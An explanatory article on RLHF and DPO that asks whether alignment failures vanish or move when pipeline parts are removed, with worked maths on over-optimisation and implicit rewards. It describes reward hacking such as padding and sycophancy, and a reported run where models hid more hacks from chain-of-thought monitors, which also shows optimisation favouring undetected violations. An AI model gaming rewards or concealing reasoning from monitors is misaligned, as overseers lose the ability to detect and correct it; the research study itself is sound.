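# Do Alignment Failures Disappear or Move When a Training Component Is Removed?

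## What does it mean for a failure to disappear or to move?

Developers train large language models in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A central method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps: developers train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model to predict them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. An alignment failure is unwanted behaviour that results from this process, such as flattery, invented facts or cheating on a test.

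The training process has many components, and developers keep finding ways to remove some of them. They may drop the network that scores answers, or let a model grade itself. If the removed component caused a failure, the failure should disappear too. But the cause may lie elsewhere, such as in the human judgments, and then the same failure can appear at another point in the pipeline.

### The parts of the pipeline

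A summariser that OpenAI built in 2020 contains most of the parts in a simple form. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to condense Reddit posts into fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They began with a model that had learned from summaries written by the posters. One copy became the policy, the model in training, and another stayed frozen as the reference model.

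Labelers then received a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these human comparisons. They are noisy, since labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

The reward model receives a post x and a summary y and produces a single number r(x, y). For each comparison, training minimises

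loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability. A difference of zero means a coin flip, and a difference of 1 means that the reward model gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance of being the labeler's choice.

The policy receives a post and produces a summary, token by token. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The reward it maximises also contains a penalty for straying from the reference model:

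R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, π₀ is the reference model's probability for the same summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer and to keep the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

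The reward model scores only finished summaries, so PPO needs a way to tell which of the thirty or forty tokens to credit. The value critic provides this by predicting the final reward from the post and the summary so far. Training makes a token more probable when the result after it is better than the critic predicted. In the summariser, the critic began as a copy of the reward model, so the two parts were less separate than they would look in a diagram.

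The last part, the monitor, is newer. It receives a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity, and produces a warning when something looks wrong. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, the older model GPT-4o read the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini and looked for cheating on programming tasks. The 2020 summariser had no monitor, but one could have been a second language model that checked each summary against the post and flagged any statement the post did not support.

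All this takes a lot of compute, so it is easy to understand why people want to simplify it. The largest version needed four networks of 6.7 billion parameters each: the policy, the reward model, the critic, and the reference model, whose probabilities are used to calculate the penalty. Its reinforcement learning run took about 320 GPU-days.

### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and KL divergence

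Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists needless length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and exploiting weaknesses in coding tasks as examples. A policy could gain reward from the summariser's reward model by padding, because the model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

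Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy score still means higher quality. Stiennon and colleagues looked for that point by training a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and having labelers judge the results. Quality rose under light optimisation, then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. One over-optimised summary, of a post about a broken refrigerator, read "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and the summary of a post about a roommate's rent included the same compromise offer and question marks.

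Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has improved at the task it was set, even on new examples, but that task was slightly the wrong one. Many researchers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" as synonyms, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does. It helps to keep the terms separate, because reward hacking refers to a behaviour and over-optimisation to the shape of a curve.

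The horizontal axis of that curve is usually KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

KL = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], over summaries drawn from the policy

Suppose only two summaries are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that gives them the same probabilities has a KL of zero. If the policy shifts to 90% and 10%, the KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. KL grows fastest when the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never write. The refrigerator summary came from a policy with a KL of about 250.

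Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned the curve into a formula. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained against the proxies. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

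R(d) = d (α − β log d)

This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty strength above. The α term is the early gain, and the β term is the growing damage from the proxy's errors. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, so larger proxies did better because their β was smaller, which makes the peak later and higher.

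### Four outcomes of removing a part

Suppose now that the summariser pads its summaries or invents facts, and the developers take a part away.

| Outcome | What happens to the cause | Example from the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| The failure disappears | It lay in the removed part and goes with it | Only the reward model overrated length, and without it the padding stops |
| The failure relocates | The same error acts at another point | The labelers overrated length too, and a policy trained directly on their choices still pads |
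| A different failure replaces it | A new cause arrives with the new arrangement | A rule that counts key words takes over the scoring, and summaries turn into lists of key words |
| The behaviour becomes harder to see | It stays, and so does the behaviour | Developers switch off the monitor, and the policy goes on inventing facts that nobody counts |

Whether a failure disappears or moves depends on where its cause is, and real cases are often a mixture of both. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarization policies wrote longer summaries than the human originals, partly because labelers preferred longer ones. With such a tight length limit, a few more words let a summary cover more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, the policies' advantage over the human summaries shrank by about five percentage points, though people still preferred the largest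 model's summaries about 65% of the time. So some of the extra length came from people's taste, which is partly reasonable, and some came from the reward model exaggerating that taste. Removing the reward model could eliminate the exaggeration at most.

The distinction affects which remedy could work. If padding has moved, better comparisons might fix it. But if a keyword rule has introduced its own fault, no number of comparisons will help, because the rule doesn't use them.

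### Three things a part can do

The expected effect of removing a training component depends on what it contributed, which may be information about what people want, optimisation pressure, or something for developers to inspect.

In the summariser the information comes from the labelers, and the reward model condenses it. Aouad and colleagues put a ceiling on what such information can buy. In their model the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain in true quality over the reference model cannot exceed

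σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

When K is the smaller term, the policy can still learn more from the comparisons. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 38%. The bell curve and independence assumptions are strong simplifications, since real responses resemble one another and a reward model can generalise between them. Still, the same functional form closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons (R² between 97% and 99%).

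The proof allows for a policy that uses the comparisons directly, so the ceiling holds however developers fit the proxy, and even if they don't fit one. This is relevant to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Removing the reward model adds no information about what people want. Removing the comparisons is a much bigger change, and something else then has to supply that information.

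Pressure is whatever pushes the policy towards a higher score. The reward model and PPO supply it together, and the critic directs it to particular tokens, so removing the critic, as methods such as GRPO do, raises different questions from removing the reward model. The reference model acts as a brake. Reducing the pressure should delay or weaken a failure, while removing the reference model should bring it on sooner. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this in their runs, where the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from the reference model but not the gold score at a given KL. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. The question remains open, since Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to the training settings.

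There is also an argument for removal, because each component that developers add to a reward gives the policy another way to exploit it, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. Removing a component that contributed little information but many ways to exploit the reward may also remove the failure it caused.

A monitor that only watches gives developers a place to look for failures but has no direct effect on the policy. If developers switch it off, the summaries stay the same and the warnings stop. Once the monitor's verdict enters the reward, the monitor also puts pressure on the policy. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if breaking a rule earns more reward than keeping it, even after the expected penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses.

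The reward model served all three functions in the summariser. It condensed the comparisons, its score drove the training, and researchers could examine it. Because it was a separate network, they could test it on the edited summaries, which exposed its bias towards length.

### How to tell the outcomes apart

To show that a failure has disappeared, researchers need to measure the same behaviour before and after removing the component. If the failure was padding, they need to measure padding, because a model can improve its average score on a general benchmark and still pad its answers.

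The measure of failure has to be independent of the removed component. Human readers are the best choice but the most expensive. Gao and colleagues used their gold model, which makes thousands of measurements practical, but its mistakes are treated as truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between summaries to evaluate models trained without a separate reward model, and found that over-optimisation persisted. A language model judge is independent of the missing reward model, though it may share some preferences with the policy.

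The amount of optimisation has to be comparable. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods at equal KL, because methods use KL at very different rates. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n reaches a KL of only about 10 even with n at 60,000, while reinforcement learning needs far more KL both to improve quality and to degrade it. At equal KL, quality may have peaked under one method and still be rising under the other. Matching on the proxy score works better, but it is impossible when developers have removed the proxy. The remaining option is to follow each method through its whole run and compare how high quality rises and how far it later falls.

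A control run is also needed, because removing one part usually disturbs others, and without a control nobody can tell which change caused the result. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes such controls for a method that updates the reward model during training. The method also changed the reference point of the KL penalty, so one control made only that change and kept the old reward model. Another control reset only the critic and the optimiser. The researchers also tuned the penalty strength for ordinary PPO, which raised its gold score, but not to the level of the new method.

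A fall in the old metric does not by itself show that a failure has disappeared. Sometimes the metric no longer applies. Without a reward model, for example, there is no gap between reward and quality to measure, however good or bad the summaries are. A metric can also become less reliable as the model changes. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

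Worse, training can lower the metric without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which training pressure reached the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Hacking-related vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61%, but solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable Google run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

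## Why does removing the reward model leave the training goal unchanged?

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the same objective that RLHF uses (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In DPO the policy learns directly from the comparisons, so training doesn't need the reward model, the critic or the sampling of new responses. Only two of the summariser's four networks remain, the policy and the reference model.

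The method works because, for a given reference model and penalty strength, each reward function has exactly one best policy. Developers can calculate the reward from that policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting a policy to the comparisons therefore also fits a reward function to them.

### From comparisons to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden quality score r, and that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

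p(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The summariser's reward model relied on the same assumption. Its predicted choice between two summaries of a post depended only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every summary's score would have left the predictions unchanged.

For a given reward, RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average of r − β log(π/π₀), the penalised reward that PPO maximised in the summariser. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that they sum to 1:

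π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose again that only two summaries are possible and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. If one summary's reward is 2.2 higher than the other's and β is 1, the best policy gives that summary a 90% probability. If β is 0.1 instead, the best policy makes it more than three billion times as likely as the other.

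Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 48 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible summaries of one post. RLHF avoids the sum by letting PPO search for π\*. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

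The first term is the implicit reward, the score that a policy assigns through its own probabilities. The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one response's reward from another's, β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

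loss = −log σ( β log [ π(preferred | x) / π₀(preferred | x) ] − β log [ π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ] )

This is the loss used to train the summariser's reward model, with the implicit reward in place of r. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is largest when the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that using only implicit rewards excludes nothing important. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each set of reward functions that differ in this way contains exactly one with Z(x) = 1, and that one is an implicit reward. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) shows that DPO and the two-stage method also have the same optimal policy if the reward model's loss has a minimum. The loss has no minimum when one response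 wins every comparison with another, because it keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows.

### What the equivalence assumes

The proof compares where the two methods would end up under ideal conditions. It assumes that both learn from the same data, that the networks can represent the optimum, and that the data cover the possible responses. Real training only approximates these conditions, some more closely than others.

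RLHF and DPO can use the same comparisons, but they use them differently. RLHF generates new responses and scores them, while DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset, which often come from another model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the DPO optimum depends on how the preferred and rejected responses are distributed, so the two methods can reach very different policies.

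Training with a reward model and training without one can give different results even when both use the same human data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and optimisation is exact. The paper also compares them on summaries of Reddit posts. Both versions started from the same model, used the same human comparisons and trained with the DPO loss. One version also fitted a reward model, used it to rank 25 new summaries for each post, and trained the policy on the best and worst of them. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from this version, although no new human judgments were added.

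Swamy and colleagues suspect that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Of the explanations they tested, this one held up best. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than implicit rewards did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries almost as well as one of the same size. Earlier experiments by Rafailov and colleagues favoured DPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Methods with the same training goal can therefore differ in how well they reach it.

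The second assumption, that the networks are expressive enough, fails because a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set every response's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the three responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1.

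Nearly all the comparisons in this case are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1. The response with reward 2 usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which makes the best response the least likely of the three. If β is 10 and the other comparisons are too few to matter, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A separate reward model is not constrained by θ, so it could learn all three rewards from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. Removing the reward model therefore creates a failure here that the full pipeline would have avoided.

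The least realistic assumption is coverage, which requires every response to have a positive chance of entering the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum under this assumption. But the summariser's 64,832 comparisons could include at most about 130,000 different summaries, spread over many posts. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the equivalence needs the implicit reward to be right for every response, whereas supervised learning can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

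The proof shows that a small error can have a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives all its probability to two responses and none to a third, and DPO underestimates the rewards of the first two by just 0.1 each. With β = 1, the probabilities of those two responses then sum to about 0.90, and the third gets the remaining 10%. With β = 0.1, the third gets 63%. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy now produces a response that the reference model never would.

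RLHF can fail in the same way if the reward model gives the third response an unlimited score. However, developers usually clip or normalise rewards. Song and colleagues proved that if no score exceeds R in size, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy cannot exceed 2R/β, but they found no such natural bound for implicit rewards. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes part of this argument. It argues that DPO training keeps a response's probability at zero if the reference model gives it zero probability, and that the trouble with unseen responses may come from weak regularisation (too little pull towards the reference model) rather than from the loss. Language models almost never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so the dispute concerns a limiting case, and the practical worry is about responses that are possible but absent from the data.

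Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods differ when the reference model strongly favours responses that people dislike. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to produce a bad summary as a good one, the good summary earns 1 more reward, and β is 0.5, the best policy is still about 14 times as likely to produce the bad summary. But this result follows from the formula for π\*, which is the target of both methods. The KL penalty preserves the reference model's preference for the bad summary with or without a reward model, so the example is better evidence against the shared objective than against the equivalence.

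### One response that nobody compared

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* isolates the coverage problem in a case with one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset holds two comparisons, one in which y₁ beat y₂ and one in which y₂ beat y₁. Neither includes y₃.

Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3, and β is 1. Equal rewards for y₁ and y₂ best explain the comparisons, so both can be set to 0. The reward for y₃ can be any number. If it is 3, the formula for the best policy gives y₃ a probability of exp(3) / (1 + 1 + exp(3)), or about 0.91.

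| Reward of y₃ | Probability of y₁ | Probability of y₂ | Probability of y₃ | DPO loss, both comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.39 |

The loss depends only on how y₁ compares with y₂, and the two are equal in every row. All of these policies therefore have the same loss, even though one almost never produces y₃ and another almost always produces it.

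A separate reward model would not resolve this. Its loss is also 1.39 whether it scores y₃ at −3, 0 or 3, and reinforcement learning on those scores would produce the same three policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states more generally that both the Bradley-Terry model and DPO identify reward differences only for responses the comparisons cover. In both pipelines, something other than the data has to determine the value of y₃. That guess is part of the reward model's score in RLHF and part of the policy's probability in DPO, so removing the reward model moves the error rather than eliminating it.

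### The general result

The example is a case of a more general result, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* adapts from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences without reinforcement learning. In this result, d is a list of the values of log π − log π₀ for every possible prompt-response pair, and Q is a matrix with one row for each comparison. Each row has +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected response, and 0 everywhere else.

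The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the product Qd, so any change to d that Q maps to zero leaves the loss unchanged. These changes form the null space of Q. In the example, the rows of Q are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the null space consists of all changes of the form (a, a, b). Because the probabilities must sum to 1, choosing a determines b, which leaves one free number. This is the freedom in the reward of y₃.

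The proposition has two conditions. Some non-zero change in the null space must involve only responses that appear in the data, and every prompt must have at least one response that does not appear there. If both hold and the loss has a minimum, it has infinitely many, and they put weight on unseen responses. The proof starts from one minimum and uses the first condition to lower the probabilities of responses in the data without changing the loss. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, so the remainder goes to an unseen response. This doesn't change the loss either, because no comparison contains that response. In the example, repeating these steps moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5, 0) towards (0, 0, 1).

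The second condition holds for practically any language task. The contradictory comparisons in the example give the loss a minimum, but even without them, different policies can have the same loss. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that each pair has two unknown probabilities, while the loss constrains only their ratio. A policy that gives the preferred response 40% and the rejected one 10% has the same loss as a policy that gives them 0.4% and 0.1%. The second policy puts the other 99.5% of its probability on responses outside the comparison.

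None of this proves that training will pick a bad minimum, and the way a neural network generalises from the responses it has seen can help it avoid one. Song and colleagues give an example in which the data lack the best response, and DPO correctly moves probability towards it while both responses in the comparisons become less likely. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a toy task with a single comparison between two sequences, where DPO and two related methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also reports that the combined probability of preferred and rejected responses gradually falls during DPO training. Whether that probability goes to good responses depends on how the network generalises, which the loss does not control.

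### Inspecting and repairing the guess

RLHF developers can catch the reward model's error on y₃ before it affects the policy. The reward model exists before reinforcement learning begins, so they can use it to score y₃, notice the score of 3 and ask people to compare y₃ with y₁. They can also limit the damage without knowing which response has the wrong score. If they clip all rewards at 1, the probability of y₃ falls from 0.91 to 0.58. If they do neither, the error reaches the policy.

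DPO produces a policy and an implicit reward together, and anyone who has kept the reference model can compute that reward from the two models' probabilities. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit reward of each candidate token to choose the next one. In tests with four models on six datasets, a separate reward model scored the results higher than ordinary DPO output in 60% to 99% of cases. The implicit reward is unreliable for improbable tokens, so the method has to exclude those tokens to avoid degenerate text.

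The implicit reward is also a poor check on the policy it comes from. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 0.91 necessarily gives y₃ the highest implicit reward too, so comparing the two can never expose the mistake. Correcting the reward means training the policy again, because there is no separate score to edit.

Developers can restore some control without bringing back the reward model. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh responses from the policy, which requires sampling but no new labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit task, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. The win rate was still lower than PPO's in comparable experiments. Swamy and colleagues doubt that better regularisation can explain the whole gap, since they found a gap even when both sides used the same regulariser.

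Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the freedom to a shortcut in standard DPO. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the labels and a part that holds the policy near the reference model. The shortcut is that standard DPO computes the second part only on the labelled responses, although that part needs no labels. When Guo and colleagues extend it to all responses, any optimum must give unseen and tied responses the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability. To make the calculation feasible, they treat all unseen responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses.

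In the three-response example, that rule gives y₃ a probability of 0.33, because y₁ and y₂ are tied and nobody has compared y₃. *Contrastive Preference Learning* uses a different rule, which gives rejected responses less weight in the loss and so favours policies that stay within the data. With the same two comparisons, it would push y₃'s probability towards zero. Each rule removes the ambiguity by adding a preference that comes from the developers, and only a comparison that includes y₃ could show which rule is closer to what people want.

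## Do models trained without a reward model still over-optimise?

When DPO was new, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave wrote in an online discussion that he expected it to give the policy similar incentives to RLHF, because both methods start from the same objective. Gleave suspected that reward hacking was still present but had become implicit instead of explicit. Gleave was not confident, and suggested repeating the over-optimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues on models trained without a reward model.

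In those 2022 experiments, answer quality rose and then fell as KL grew. With a larger reward model, quality peaked higher and at a larger KL. A larger policy wrote better answers overall and gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at about the same KL as a smaller policy's, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. The amount of over-optimisation therefore depended mostly on the reward model, a role the policy itself fills in DPO.

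### The same curve without a reward model

Rafael Rafailov, the first author of the DPO paper, and other researchers ran this kind of test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (June 2024). They trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They used three losses, which all depend on the margin m, the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

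| Method | Loss | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss keeps falling, however large the margin |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | (m − 1)² | The loss rises again once the margin passes 1 |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss stays at zero once the margin reaches 1 |

For each model size and loss, the team tried seven values of the penalty strength β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the team used the models' win rates in place of the gold score.

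With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The same thing happened within single runs. When β was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after about a quarter of the data and then got worse, while KL kept rising. Repeated passes over the same examples cannot explain this decline, because it began before the models had seen all the comparisons once.

The data are much better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for Gao and colleagues' exact formula, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of KL. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL, but a curve quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. These two curves differ most far beyond the peak. Gao and colleagues' curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks, and the quadratic in d returns at twice the d at which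 it peaks.

Model size mattered more than it had for policies trained with a separate reward model. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to over-optimisation. This resembles what Gao and colleagues found for reward models of different sizes, which makes sense if the policy also acts as the reward model. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different models and judges.

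IPO did better than the other two losses. It ended with lower KL at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO over-optimised little or not at all. This is likely because IPO penalises a margin that grows too large, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little as the margin widens. Severe over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable without a reward model, and the choice of loss can prevent much of it.

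Correcting for length was less successful. To discourage padding, the team added a length penalty when training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty improved length-controlled win rates, but the hump remained and may have become more pronounced, so the policy must have been exploiting features other than length too.

The team also measured how well the length of a response predicted its implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features. If so, a small KL budget has a drawback as well as a benefit, because it makes the model rely more on features such as length.

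Over-optimisation is also hard to spot from the training statistics. A developer can check how often the implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, but for DPO and SLiC this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. The training loss did not predict the win rate any better. To find the peak, a person or a judge model has to read new responses from the policy.

The original test covered a small range of models and relied mainly on one judge, although it also found similar trends with Gemma 2 2B and on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison on Anthropic's dialogues, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5.2 as the judge. DPO's win rate against the reference model again peaked and then declined, while its accuracy on held-out human comparisons of other models' answers kept improving.

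### Is the implicit reward less accurate?

If the policy also serves as a reward model, over-optimisation may depend on how accurate that reward is. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on the same comparisons and tested how often each ranked the preferred response higher. They used three base models and three training datasets.

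On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The implicit model's accuracy on those datasets was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

Differences of this size can affect training. Lin and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the ranking. Ordinary DPO gave Gemma 2B a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on a standard set of instructions. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

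Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. An explicit reward model turns the whole response into a vector, its hidden representation, and calculates a score from that vector. Suppose the vector is h for some unseen response, h⁺ for the preferred response in a training example and h⁻ for the rejected one. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one small step changes the unseen response's reward by an amount proportional to

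⟨ h, h⁺ − h⁻ ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A paraphrase of the preferred response usually has a similar vector, so its reward rises too, even if it shares no words with the original.

The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to 1, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. Training on an answer that starts with "I agree" can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase that starts with "That's right".

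In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording changed.

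Realistic data gave a more mixed picture. The figures below are average accuracies across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
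| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was clearly better when the wording changed, sometimes by a very large margin. But after training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points better on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They also found a gap of more than ten points on new examples from the chat dataset, whereas Lin and colleagues had found almost none. The implicit reward does have a disadvantage, but it depends on the task and the training set-up.

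### Is judging easier than writing?

The implicit reward may also be weak because the same network has to both judge answers and write them, and writing is often harder than judging. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this difference in difficulty to explain why DPO generalises less well, and adds that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit.

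Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained reward models on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit reward. But the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid cycles when asked to write one.

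This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. With β = 0.1, a valid route can gain one point of reward over the invalid ones if its probability relative to theirs rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model produced a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy would still produce one only about once in 45 million, even though its implicit reward could rank every pair correctly.

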